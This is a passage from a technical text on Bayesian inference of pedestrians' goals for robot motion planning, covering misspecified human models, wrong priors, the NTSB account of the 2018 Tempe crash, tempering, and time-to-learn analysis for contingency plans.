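$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\ln \frac{p_{g_1}(u)}{p_{g_2}(u)}\right] = K(p_0,p_{g_2}) - K(p_0,p_{g_1})$$

because $p_0$ cancels. After $n$ observations, the log-odds are roughly $n$ times this difference, plus whatever the prior contributed. If $g_1$ has the smaller divergence, the sum grows without limit and the belief in $g_1$ approaches one.

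How fast the robot becomes certain depends only on the gap between the two divergences. Divergences of 10 and 10.5 make it certain as fast as divergences of 0 and 0.5, although the model describes the person hardly at all in the first case and perfectly in the second. Bayes' rule divides by the total, which removes any sign that every likelihood was low. If the robot is 99% sure of the door, that shows the door explains the walk better than the desk does, not that the person is going to the door.

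For a short list of goals, the argument holds if one goal is strictly closest, with a finite divergence and a prior above zero, and if the average evidence converges as observations accumulate. It does converge when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Models with infinitely many parameter values require further conditions. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove that the posterior concentrates for independent observations when the prior puts enough probability near the closest distribution and the model is not too complex, in a sense they define.

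The result also assumes that the robot keeps all its evidence instead of forgetting some of it.

### An unlisted destination

The two goals are again at +45 and −45 degrees, and the assumed heading noise is 45 degrees. The person walks steadily at +5 degrees, towards a vending machine that the designer left off the list of goals. Each step adds 5/22.5, or 0.22, to the log-odds for $g_1$. After 20 steps the log-odds are 4.4 and the belief in $g_1$ is 0.99, although the person's heading has been 40 degrees off the direction of $g_1$ throughout. With the 2% mixing from the previous section, the belief would level off at 0.96.

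If the vending machine had been on the list, each of those steps would have favored it over $g_1$ by $40^2/(2\cdot 45^2)$, or 0.40. With equal priors, twenty steps would have made it about 2,700 times as probable as $g_1$. The observations contained strong evidence against $g_1$, but the update could not use it because the list had no better hypothesis to compare with $g_1$.

The assumed noise has a large effect on how fast this happens. Evidence under the Gaussian model is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so a designer who halves the noise to 22.5 degrees quadruples it, and five steps are enough to reach 0.99. The number of measurements per second matters just as much:

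| Assumed heading noise | Measurements per second | Log-odds added by each | Time to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2 | 0.22 | 10 s |
| 22.5° | 2 | 0.89 | 2.5 s |
| 45° | 30 | 0.22 | 0.7 s |
| 22.5° | 30 | 0.89 | 0.2 s |

The person does the same thing in every row. In the last row, the robot assigns 99% probability to the wrong goal after the person has moved about 17 centimetres.

### More frames, same walk

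The faster camera raises the robot's certainty more quickly because the update multiplies the likelihoods of all the frames, which is correct only if the person's deviations from the goal's bearing are independent from frame to frame. Someone who is walking 40 degrees to one side of the door in one frame will almost certainly still be doing so a thirtieth of a second later, so the second frame adds little new information.

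A standard formula shows how much repetition costs. Suppose the heading error in each frame has correlation $\rho$ with the error in the frame before, and depends on earlier frames only through that one. Then $n$ frames carry as much evidence about the average heading as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n-(n-2)\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, the thirty frames in one second are worth about 2.5 independent frames, so a robot that counts all thirty overstates its evidence twelvefold. With a correlation of 0.99, they are worth little more than one.

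Designers often accept errors like this to save computation. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem and Misspecified Models*, gives simplified dependence between observations as a typical example of misspecification, since the full dependence can take too long to compute. The simplest precaution for a robot is to update less often. Observations half a second apart overlap much less than consecutive frames, although a person whose goal isn't on the robot's list will still deviate in the same direction from one half-second to the next.

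### Walking straight between the goals

Now suppose the person walks straight ahead, midway between the two goals. Every step fits both goals equally well, so the belief stays at 50/50. Although the robot is uncertain about the goal, its forecast assigns almost no probability to the space directly in front of the person.

The human model draws a new heading error at every step, so errors to the left and right tend to cancel. Under $g_1$, a single heading has a standard deviation of 45 degrees, but the average of ten headings has a standard deviation of only $45/\sqrt{10}$, or 14 degrees. The straight path's average heading of 0 degrees is therefore 3.2 standard deviations from the heading toward $g_1$, and equally far from the heading toward $g_2$. The 50/50 belief mixes two forecasts that both give the person's real path a low probability.

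The forecast gives an 11% chance that the person's heading on the next step will be within 10 degrees of straight ahead, but a 0.7% chance that their average heading over the next ten steps will be. A planner with a collision threshold of 1% could therefore accept a path that crosses directly in front of the person.

Replanning only partly makes up for this. As the robot gets closer to the crossing point, it forecasts fewer steps ahead, so the errors have fewer steps over which to cancel and the straight path becomes more probable. With 45 degrees of noise, the probability passes 1% when the person is eight steps away, which gives the robot four seconds to react at two steps a second. With 22.5 degrees, it passes 1% only at two steps, which leaves one second.

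The model needs a way to represent a person who keeps going straight, such as a third goal. Widening the noise is a poor substitute, because the designer would have to assume a heading noise of 142 degrees to bring the straight path within one standard deviation after ten steps, which amounts to assuming that people walk in almost any direction.

Random variation in the person's heading can also break the tie between the goals. If the heading varies by 10 degrees from step to step, the evidence is zero on average, but the random contributions add up. After 100 steps without forgetting, the robot has about a 30% chance of being at least 99% sure of one goal or the other. Ramamoorthi and colleagues assume a single closest distribution because the belief may not settle when two are equally close.

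### Sources of error in the likelihood

A missing goal causes the longest-lasting error, because the person's behavior keeps favoring the wrong hypothesis for as long as they walk. An obstacle that the robot cannot detect causes a shorter one. Suppose someone heading for $g_2$ first has to go around a spill and takes five steps at +10 degrees. These steps add 2.2 to the log-odds for $g_1$ and raise the robot's belief in it to 0.90. Once past the spill, the person takes two steps straight at $g_2$, and the belief in $g_1$ drops to 0.14. The robot recovers, but it was wrong while the person was doing something unexpected.

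A wrong noise level affects the robot's confidence more than its choice of goal. In the two-goal example, the evidence is proportional to the heading, so the average heading determines which goal the belief favors in the long run, and the assumed noise determines how soon. The shape of the noise matters little for the same reason. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a similar result for regression: a Bayesian model that assumes bell-shaped errors can still recover the right curve when the errors have some other shape. Even with the wrong noise, the belief can therefore reach the right goal if that goal is on the list. The forecast will still be too narrow or too wide, though inferring beta can reduce that error.

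The value function can be wrong too. The Boltzmann model with distance as its value assumes that a person wants a short route and can tell which steps lead to one. In an example from *Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a simulated person on a grid plans at most four steps ahead, so they go to a reward at the bottom and never notice the one at the top. A Boltzmann model can explain the same path only if the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one. In the paper's tests on random decision problems and a simulated car, always assuming a Boltzmann person with a beta of 10 did far more harm than the irrational behavior itself. When the robot had the correct model of a person's irrationality, it could still learn what they wanted.

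### Near-duplicate actions

The last source of error is the list of possible actions, which a designer can easily get wrong by accident. The Boltzmann model divides by a sum over every action on the list, so each action's probability depends on what else is listed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person choosing between two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the designer adds two more routes on the right that barely differ from the existing one, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, though the left route has not changed.

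They tested this in a browser with 80 participants, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route drawn on a grid, and 47.5% picked the left. The other group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41% picked the left. The Boltzmann model, fitted to the first group's choices, predicted 23%.

Duplicate actions also distort what a robot infers. Suppose a person can only step towards $g_1$ or towards $g_2$, and each step has a reward of 1 if they want that goal and 0 if they want the other. With a beta of 2, either step adds 2 to the log-odds of its own goal. But if the robot's model lists the step towards $g_1$ as three nearly identical actions, each of them adds only 1.2 for $g_1$, while a step towards $g_2$ adds 2.8 for $g_2$. A person who alternates between the two directions has shown no preference, yet every pair of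 steps shifts the log-odds by 1.6 towards $g_2$. Starting from even odds, the robot is 99% sure of $g_2$ after three pairs.

Bobu and colleagues describe the general pattern as under-learning from behavior that resembles many listed alternatives and over-learning from behavior that resembles few. Their alternative, called LESS, divides each path's exponentiated reward by the amount of similar paths around it:

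$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s(\phi(\xi),\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, $\phi(\xi)$ is its list of features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, $R$ is the reward, and $s$ measures how similar two paths are. Three nearly identical paths then share roughly the probability of one. LESS predicted that 47.5% of the second group would go left, much closer to the observed 41%.

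The evidence is suggestive but limited. Participants picked a drawn line instead of walking, and they favored one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted. In another experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm to show it how to carry a mug. The robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of possible paths. On one task, its inferences from a single demonstration varied less between samples with LESS than with the Boltzmann model, but only for samples of up to 100 paths. When Bobu and colleagues pooled everyone's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. LESS also depends on the designer choosing the right features to measure similarity.

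### How much a small model error matters

Every model of human behavior is wrong to some degree, so a designer needs to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong conclusions. Most of the theory on this question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer what someone values from how they act. Its results are about inferred preferences, and a goal is a simple kind of preference.

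Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Both results concern the single parameter value that best fits the data, not a full belief, though with enough data a belief usually concentrates near that value.

The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, as headings are. For any data set and any assumed human model, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the inferred parameters are badly wrong, with a squared error greater than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. In the proof, this person differs from the model almost only in the probabilities of the exact actions in the data set. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, since someone who often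 steps at 12.0 degrees would also often step at 12.1.

The encouraging result limits the expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[K(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side has the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour, $\pi^*$, and the behaviour the model predicts, $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The condition is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, must curve downwards at least as sharply as the constant $c$ requires. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further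 must never make vanilla more likely. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

They also tested the relationship in a lunar lander game, where the goal to be inferred was the position of the landing pad. They recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate their play. As the assumed human model moved from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps. The program stood in for real people in this test, so the result covers only the habits it had picked up.

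Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the much more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure an error. Multiplying all of a person's values by ten changes the parameters a lot but leaves the ranking of every possible plan unchanged. Conversely, two sets of values can be numerically close and rank the plans in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero exactly when the rankings agree. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of values fits the data, when in most real problems several fit equally well. They add that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds.

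Their objections are sound, but the pessimistic conclusion matters more for some uses than others. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning what a person really wants. They note that someone who only wants to imitate behavior can use the wrong preferences, as long as these help with the imitation. A robot that predicts how people will walk through a room where it has already watched many others is close to this second case. It is closer to the first when its designer relies on the learned preferences in a new building or after the furniture has moved. Being able to reuse preferences in this way is one of the main attractions of goal-based models.

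When the robot considers only a short list of goals, a small change in a person's behavior can reverse its belief. In the two-goal example, the robot becomes certain of $g_1$ if someone walks at +5 degrees and certain of $g_2$ if they walk at −5 degrees. The smooth limit of Hong and colleagues does not cover this sensitivity.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, lists two ways to reduce misspecification: adding detail to the model by hand and learning the likelihood from data. Learning is limited, however, because a single data set cannot reveal both what people want and how they act on it, even with a preference for simple explanations. The paper cites a proof of this by Armstrong and Mindermann. For example, someone who walks to the vending machine may want to be there, or may want to reach the door and choose their steps badly.

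### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The 2019 accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the system predicted her path.

The system first classified each detected object, for example as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. It then generated possible paths from the object's recent positions and a typical goal for its class. It usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross only from their measured velocity, and only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

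The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and never classified her as a pedestrian. These are the main changes in its output:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the test vehicle |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the test vehicle |
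| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The system never predicted that the woman was walking across the road. It first placed her fully in the test vehicle's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when it classified her as a bicycle in that lane. By then it could no longer steer around her, and it was designed to delay emergency braking for another second.

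This case illustrates a missing hypothesis, but the report does not describe a Bayesian tracker, and the system did not build up false certainty as the two-goal example does. The NTSB also gives two other reasons for the wrong prediction. The system never identified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her. Other failures contributed to the crash itself, including the safety operator watching a video on her phone.

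Uber could have foreseen the gap, because its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks. After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal and made the system keep an object's history when reclassifying it. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Because several things had changed, the simulation does not show how much the new goal contributed.

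### Tempering the update

Most remedies for a wrong likelihood change the human model or the planner. *Tempering* changes the update itself by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ (eta) between 0 and 1:

$$b_{\text{new}}(g) \propto P(u \mid x,g)^{\eta}\; b(g)$$

Raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ multiplies the log-odds evidence from each observation by $\eta$. A power of 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged.

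Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that a wrong likelihood can mislead Bayesian inference even when the hypothesis space contains a good answer. They fitted curves to simulated data whose true average was a flat line at zero. About half the points were scattered around the line, and the other half lay exactly on it, at the origin. Their model wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was among the hypotheses, had substantial prior probability and was the closest to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Yet with more data, the belief moved towards increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly.

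Their example shows that the concentration result can fail when its conditions are not met. The example depends on a model with many or infinitely many parameters, so it does not overturn the simple argument for a short list of goals. Grünwald and van Ommen say that more study is needed to learn whether the same thing happens with real data.

A method called SafeBayes chooses the power by going through the data in order and scoring each candidate on how well the resulting belief predicts each new observation from the earlier ones. In one example with 100 data points, it chose a power of about 0.4 and removed most of the overfitting. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. Treating the power as one more unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule did not work nearly as well.

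Tempering is most useful against overcounted evidence. If thirty frames carry only as much evidence as 2.5 independent ones, a power of about 0.08 corrects for the overcounting. When the person is heading for the unlisted vending machine, tempering only delays the error. With a power of 0.25, the robot takes about 80 steps to reach 0.99 instead of 20. Correct conclusions slow down by the same factor, so when someone walks straight to $g_1$, the robot needs ten steps instead of three to be 99% sure.

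SafeBayes would probably not choose a low power in the vending machine case. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that it picks a power far below 1 only when the ordinary belief fails to concentrate. Here the belief concentrates quickly on $g_1$, which predicts each step better than $g_2$. The designer would have to set a low power by hand.

Tempering cannot add the missing goal, whatever the power, because the vending machine has a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is still zero. With an even prior, tempering multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, which does not change their sign, so $g_1$ remains the more probable goal. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for Power Posterior Mean Estimation*, prove a similar result for smooth models with a few continuous parameters: with enough data, tempering widens the belief but does not move its center. Tempering also does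 not help when the person walks straight between the goals, because the belief is already 50/50 and the forecast still gives their actual path a probability of 0.7%.

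## How a wrong prior delays correction

If the likelihood is sound, a robot that starts by favoring the wrong goal will normally correct itself as it watches the person. How long this takes depends on the prior it gave the right goal and on how clearly the person's movements indicate that goal.

### Zero priors and small priors

If a goal's prior is zero, its probability stays at zero however much evidence favors it. Forgetting by mixing in the initial belief doesn't help, since that belief also gives the goal zero probability. A designer should therefore give every listed goal some probability, even if nobody has been seen choosing it. If none of the last 50 visitors went to the door, adding one to the count for each of the two goals gives the door a prior of 1/52, or about 0.02.

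A small prior only costs time. If the right goal has prior $b$ and each observation adds $e$ to its log-odds, the belief reaches a level $c$ after

$$n = \frac{1}{e}\left(\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \ln\frac{1-b}{b}\right)$$

observations, rounded up. Take the two goals at ±45 degrees again, with a heading noise of 45 degrees, so that a step at $m$ degrees adds $m/22.5$ for $g_1$. The person is going to $g_1$, and the robot needs a belief of 0.9:

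| Prior for $g_1$ | Log-odds evidence needed | Steps if heading straight for $g_1$ (+45°) | Steps if heading only slightly to its side (+5°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 4 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 5 | 41 |

Lowering the prior from 0.5 to 0.1 delays correction by one step if the person heads straight for the goal and by ten steps if they head only 5 degrees to its side. At two steps a second, those delays are half a second and five seconds. The robot needs the same amount of extra evidence in both cases, but it accumulates nine times more slowly in the second. A wrong prior is therefore most dangerous when the person's behavior is ambiguous.

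The delay can be long enough to cause a collision. In the earlier example, a robot planned to cross the route to the desk in three seconds, with a 30% chance of collision if the person was going to the desk and 0.1% if they were going to the door. Suppose the person is going to the desk but the robot's prior for the desk is 0.01. The robot then calculates a 0.4% risk of collision, and a planner with a 1% threshold accepts the path before the person has taken a step. If the person heads straight for the desk, one step raises the calculated risk above 1%. If they head 5 degrees to one side of it, raising the risk that far takes six steps, assuming the two collision probabilities stay the same. By then three seconds have passed and the robot is already crossing.

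Forgetting makes a skewed prior last longer because the program keeps mixing that prior back into the belief. With 2% mixing and an initial belief of 0.1 in $g_1$, the 5-degree walker needs 27 steps instead of 20. If the program mixes in an even belief instead, a skewed starting belief doesn't have this effect.

A wrong prior can come from a person changing goals as well as from the designer, because the robot's belief about the old goal becomes its prior for the new one. In *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information*, Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and colleagues (2026) monitored a Bayesian estimator of human operators' goals. In one scenario, the estimator began all 60 episodes rating a wrong goal most probable, with more than 70% confidence in 42 of them. The paper's score for the true goal later rose from 0.142 to 0.966, so the estimator recovered.

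A more informative likelihood can shorten the ambiguous period. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) argues that existing methods recognize goals poorly from ambiguous early movement because they do not learn how people travel to each goal. Its method learns this from recorded paths with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples by removing noise in stages. It still uses Bayes' rule to turn the result into a belief over goals.

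### Computing the time to learn

The table above assumes a fixed heading, but a person can change direction, and walls or furniture change what each step reveals. *Time-to-learn* analysis computes how long the belief could take to reach a chosen level, given a set of actions the person might take. Bansal and colleagues included an early version in their prediction framework, and Bajcsy and colleagues developed it in their 2021 paper.

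The method treats the robot's learning as a physical system that someone could steer. The state of this system is the pair $z = (x, b)$: where the person is and what the robot believes. The input is the person's action $u$, which changes both parts. The motion model moves the person, and Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$z_{\text{next}} = f(z,u) = \big(f_H(x,u),\; \text{Bayes}(b,x,u)\big)$$

The designer then picks a goal $g^*$ to treat as the true one and a required belief, such as 0.9. The function $l(z) = 0.9 - b(g^*)$ is zero or negative once the belief is high enough. The program works backwards from there, with $V_0(z) = l(z)$ and

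$$V_{k+1}(z) = \min\Big\{\, l(z),\; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} V_k\big(f(z,u)\big) \Big\}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of allowed actions. If $V_k(z)$ is zero or less, some sequence of allowed actions brings the belief to 0.9 within $k$ steps. The smallest such $k$, multiplied by the time between observations, is the best-case time to learn.

The worst-case calculation replaces the inner minimum with a maximum. A state then counts as $k+1$ steps away only if every allowed action leads to a state at most $k$ steps away. The result is the time by which the robot will have learned the goal, even if the person always chooses the least helpful allowed action. Since the robot doesn't know the true goal, the designer repeats the calculation for each possible goal and uses the longest time.

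Working backwards finds the whole path that reveals the person's goal fastest or slowest. Choosing the most or least revealing step each time may not find that path, because a step that reveals little now may take the person to a place where their next step reveals a lot. In a simulated living room, Bajcsy and colleagues found that the fastest way to reveal a goal on the left was to move left immediately, before going forward, and the slowest was to zigzag. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes similar behavior in a simulated pedestrian trained to act against a vehicle, which learned to move so that the vehicle's belief stayed close to uniform.

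### Which actions the person may take

The worst-case time depends heavily on the set $\mathcal{U}$. If it contains every physically possible action, the imagined person can abandon their goal just to mislead the robot, and the answer becomes very conservative. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore usually restrict the set to actions that are likely enough for someone with the goal being analyzed:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{u : P(u \mid x, g^*) \ge \delta\}$$

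The two-goal example shows how much the action threshold $\delta$ matters. The person is going to $g_1$, and the prior for $g_1$ is 0.1:

| Allowed headings | Lowest allowed density, relative to the peak | Longest time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30° of $g_1$ | 80% | 7 steps |
| Within 40° of $g_1$ | 67% | 20 steps |
| Within 45° of $g_1$ | 61% | Never |

The best case is two steps in every row. A modest change in the threshold raises the worst case from three and a half seconds to infinity. In the last row, the allowed set includes walking straight ahead, which adds no evidence, so the imagined person can keep the robot undecided indefinitely.

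A high threshold gives a short time, but even a person who follows the human model exactly may take longer. With 45 degrees of heading noise, half of that person's steps fall outside the 30-degree range. Many of those steps are more informative than the analysis assumes, but the belief would still be below 0.9 about 3.5% of the time after seven steps, and almost never after 20. The seven-step bound is least reliable when someone deviates in the same direction throughout, for instance to walk around an obstacle. A person who stays 40 degrees off, on the side nearer $g_2$, needs 20 steps instead of seven.

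### Plans that branch

A robot can use the worst-case time in a *contingency plan*, which starts with a single path and later splits into one continuation for each possible goal. The shared path has to be safe whatever the person intends, while each continuation only has to be safe for its own goal. This is because the robot expects to know the goal by the *branching time*, when the plan splits. If it is still unsure then, it may be in a position from which no path is safe for every likely goal.

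Bajcsy and colleagues tested this in simulation with an autonomous car turning left at an intersection without traffic lights. An oncoming car, driven by a simulated person, would either go straight or turn left. The planner minimized

$$J_{\text{share}} + \sum_g b(g)\,J_{\text{cont}}(g)$$

where the shared cost penalizes collisions under both maneuvers, and each continuation's cost penalizes collisions under only one. The belief appears as a weight, so a wrong prior also makes the planner care less about the continuation it will need.

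The human model allowed three steering actions. For the worst-case calculation, the authors excluded any action with a probability below 0.27 and required a belief of 0.9. They compared the resulting branching time with a rule-of-thumb value of 0.3265 seconds and with a planner that guarded against both maneuvers throughout. The starting speeds varied, as did the other driver's true goal. These are the averages:

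| Planner | Prior | Closest distance between cars | Distance left to the robot's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | Not used | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| Rule-of-thumb branching time | Correct | 0.19 m | 5.13 m |
| | Uniform | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| | Wrong | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| Worst-case branching time | Correct | 0.58 m | 2.33 m |
| | Uniform | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |
| | Wrong | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

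A negative distance means the cars overlapped. The robot observed the other car every 0.0891 seconds, so the rule of thumb left time for only three full observation intervals before the plan split. With the computed time, the prior hardly affected the closest distance, but a wrong prior left the robot 5.25 metres from its goal instead of 2.33. The robot still got closer to its goal than it did with the planner that never committed.

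These averages do not show that every run was safe. With the computed time, the closest distance had a standard deviation of 0.77 to 0.88 metres, larger than its average, and the paper does not report the number of collisions. Bajcsy and colleagues also compared the computed time with only one short branching time, chosen to illustrate the effect an uninformed choice can have. The comparison shows that about a third of a second was too short, but a longer fixed time might have worked as well as the computed one.

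### Estimating the branching time while driving

Later planners mostly estimate the branching time as they run. In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) suppose that the person follows the predicted path for each goal perfectly, calculate when the belief would become certain enough in each case, and use the latest of those times. This takes little computation and accounts for the current belief, but it assumes a cooperative person. In the two-goal example, with a prior of 0.1 and their certainty threshold, the method would predict that the belief becomes certain enough after three steps, but with the 5-degree walker it would take 24.

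Their planner, which also models how the person responds to the robot, failed in fewer than 1% of simulated runs at every noise level they tested. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often. In two runs that the paper shows in detail, the first observations made the robot favor the wrong goal even though it had started with a uniform prior, and a planner that committed to the most probable goal collided. Peters and colleagues also tested a planner that knew the true time of certainty in advance. It was even more efficient, which suggests that better estimates would help.

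Replanning gives these systems a chance to correct a bad estimate. If the person's intention is still unclear, a new plan can postpone the branch, but only while the robot can still wait. In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) compute how long it can wait from the vehicle's acceleration and available space. In one intersection scene, the vehicle needed 1.7 seconds to become certain enough but could postpone its decision for only 0.9 seconds, so the planner replaced its faster option with a more cautious one that allowed a longer wait. Without this check, the same planner failed to cross safely. The check mattered less in 100 random merging simulations, where it raised the number of successful merges from 94 to 96, with no collisions either way.

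The term "branching time" has two meanings. In *Contingency Games*, it is the time when the robot expects to know enough about the person's intentions, while *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (2025) defines it as the last moment a target is still reachable. A contingency plan is sound only if the robot expects to know enough before the target becomes unreachable.

With several people, a single branching time must also be late enough for the slowest to reveal their goal. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a separate branching time. In 100 simulations with two people whose goals became clear at different times, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the two people were close together and the second moved late, leaving the robot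 little time to react.

These planners still depend on the belief being right when the plan splits. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) assumes complete certainty about everyone's intent from that moment on. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, that methods for choosing the branching time rely heavily on accurate predictions with well-calibrated uncertainty. A worst-case calculation also relies on the human model, but it allows for a person who is slow to reveal their goal.

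### Recognizing a predictable walker

Bansal and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a robot has to decide whether a person is walking straight ahead with little variation or moving in random directions. Under the first hypothesis, the person's heading follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Under the second, every direction is equally likely. The first hypothesis is true, but the robot gives it a prior probability of only 0.1.

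Reaching a belief of 0.9 takes at least 3.2 seconds, when the person walks exactly straight, and at most 11.2 seconds, when they keep a steady heading about 15 degrees to one side. Bansal and colleagues describe that heading as the least likely action their threshold of 0.3 still allows, though the Gaussian formula puts the limit nearer 13 degrees. With ordinary Bayesian updates, the two cases take two and seven observations, the same ratio as the times. On another robot, the number of seconds depends on how often it observes the person.

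The threshold again determines whether a worst-case time exists. Random movement gives every heading a density of 0.159 per radian. If the threshold were lower than that, the allowed set would include headings that are more likely under the random hypothesis, and a predictable person could walk at such an angle indefinitely without the robot recognizing that they are predictable.

### Noticing that the model has failed

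Bajcsy and colleagues also asked how soon a robot could discover that its human model does not fit. In a simulated bookstore, the robot assumes that a person is walking to the door but also tracks a belief about whether beta is 0 or 1. A beta of 0 means that the modeled goal has no influence on the person's actions. The person may take any action, and the researchers look for the actions that would most quickly raise the robot's belief that beta is 0 to 90%.

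With an even prior, this best-case time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds across 1,010 starting positions. A person in the open space near the door can walk directly away from it, which quickly contradicts the model. In a cramped corner, every step that avoids the shelves could also plausibly begin a route to the door. In another test with eight priors, the more weight the prior gave the robot's model, the longer the robot took to detect that the model was wrong.

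The simulated person walks at up to 0.6 metres per second, so they can cover about half a metre in 0.9 seconds, the fastest of these times, and 1.6 metres in 2.72 seconds. The robot's predictions start to widen before the belief reaches 90%, but until then the robot still gives substantial weight to a model that does not describe the person.

### Choosing a prior and a replanning rate

A prior based on past visitors usually shortens the average delay but lengthens the longest ones. Suppose 90% of people go to $g_2$ and 10% to $g_1$, and everyone heads only 5 degrees to the side of their goal. With an even prior, the robot needs ten steps to reach a probability of 0.9 for anyone's goal. With a 90/10 prior, it needs none for the majority and 20 for the rest, an average of two. If the robot has time to wait, the 90/10 prior is better. If it will act on the initial 90%, the designer has to consider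 what happens to the one person in ten who is going to $g_1$. The 90/10 prior also loses its advantage if visitors' habits change or the robot moves to another building.

Time-to-learn analysis lets a designer compare priors by how long they take to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues applied it to a robot that keeps a single estimate, rather than a belief over possible values, of how much a person cares about avoiding obstacles relative to reaching their goal. When the estimate started at 0.9, which represents a strong preference for avoiding obstacles, the robot needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that the person mainly wanted to reach their goal. When it started at 0.25, the robot could learn any other value in under 2.2 seconds. People in the room they analyzed had to walk around obstacles whether they cared more about avoiding them or about reaching their goal, so their early steps did little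 to correct the initial estimate.

Bajcsy and colleagues warn that a robot must replan faster than the best-case time to learn, or it will react too late to unmodeled behavior. Fast replanning is not enough by itself. If learning takes at least 2.72 seconds, a robot that replans ten times a second will make 27 plans before its belief can reach the required level. The designer has to add the learning time to the time needed to compute a plan and to stop or turn, and keep the robot far enough from the person to cover the total. Because learning is slower in cramped places, Bajcsy and colleagues recommend more caution there.

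### What the time bound leaves out

The calculation is practical only when there are a few parameters. With two goals, the grid needs two dimensions for the person's position and one for the belief, so at 100 values per dimension it has a million points. With ten goals, the belief alone needs nine dimensions, and the grid has $10^{22}$ points. Bajcsy and colleagues studied only small problems and left approximate methods for larger ones to future work.

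All the tests used simulated people, so the intersection results do not show how often real drivers would stay within the 0.27 threshold. The worst-case time is guaranteed only for people who stay within it. A designer could check this on recorded movement by counting how often the belief takes longer than the computed time to reach 0.9.

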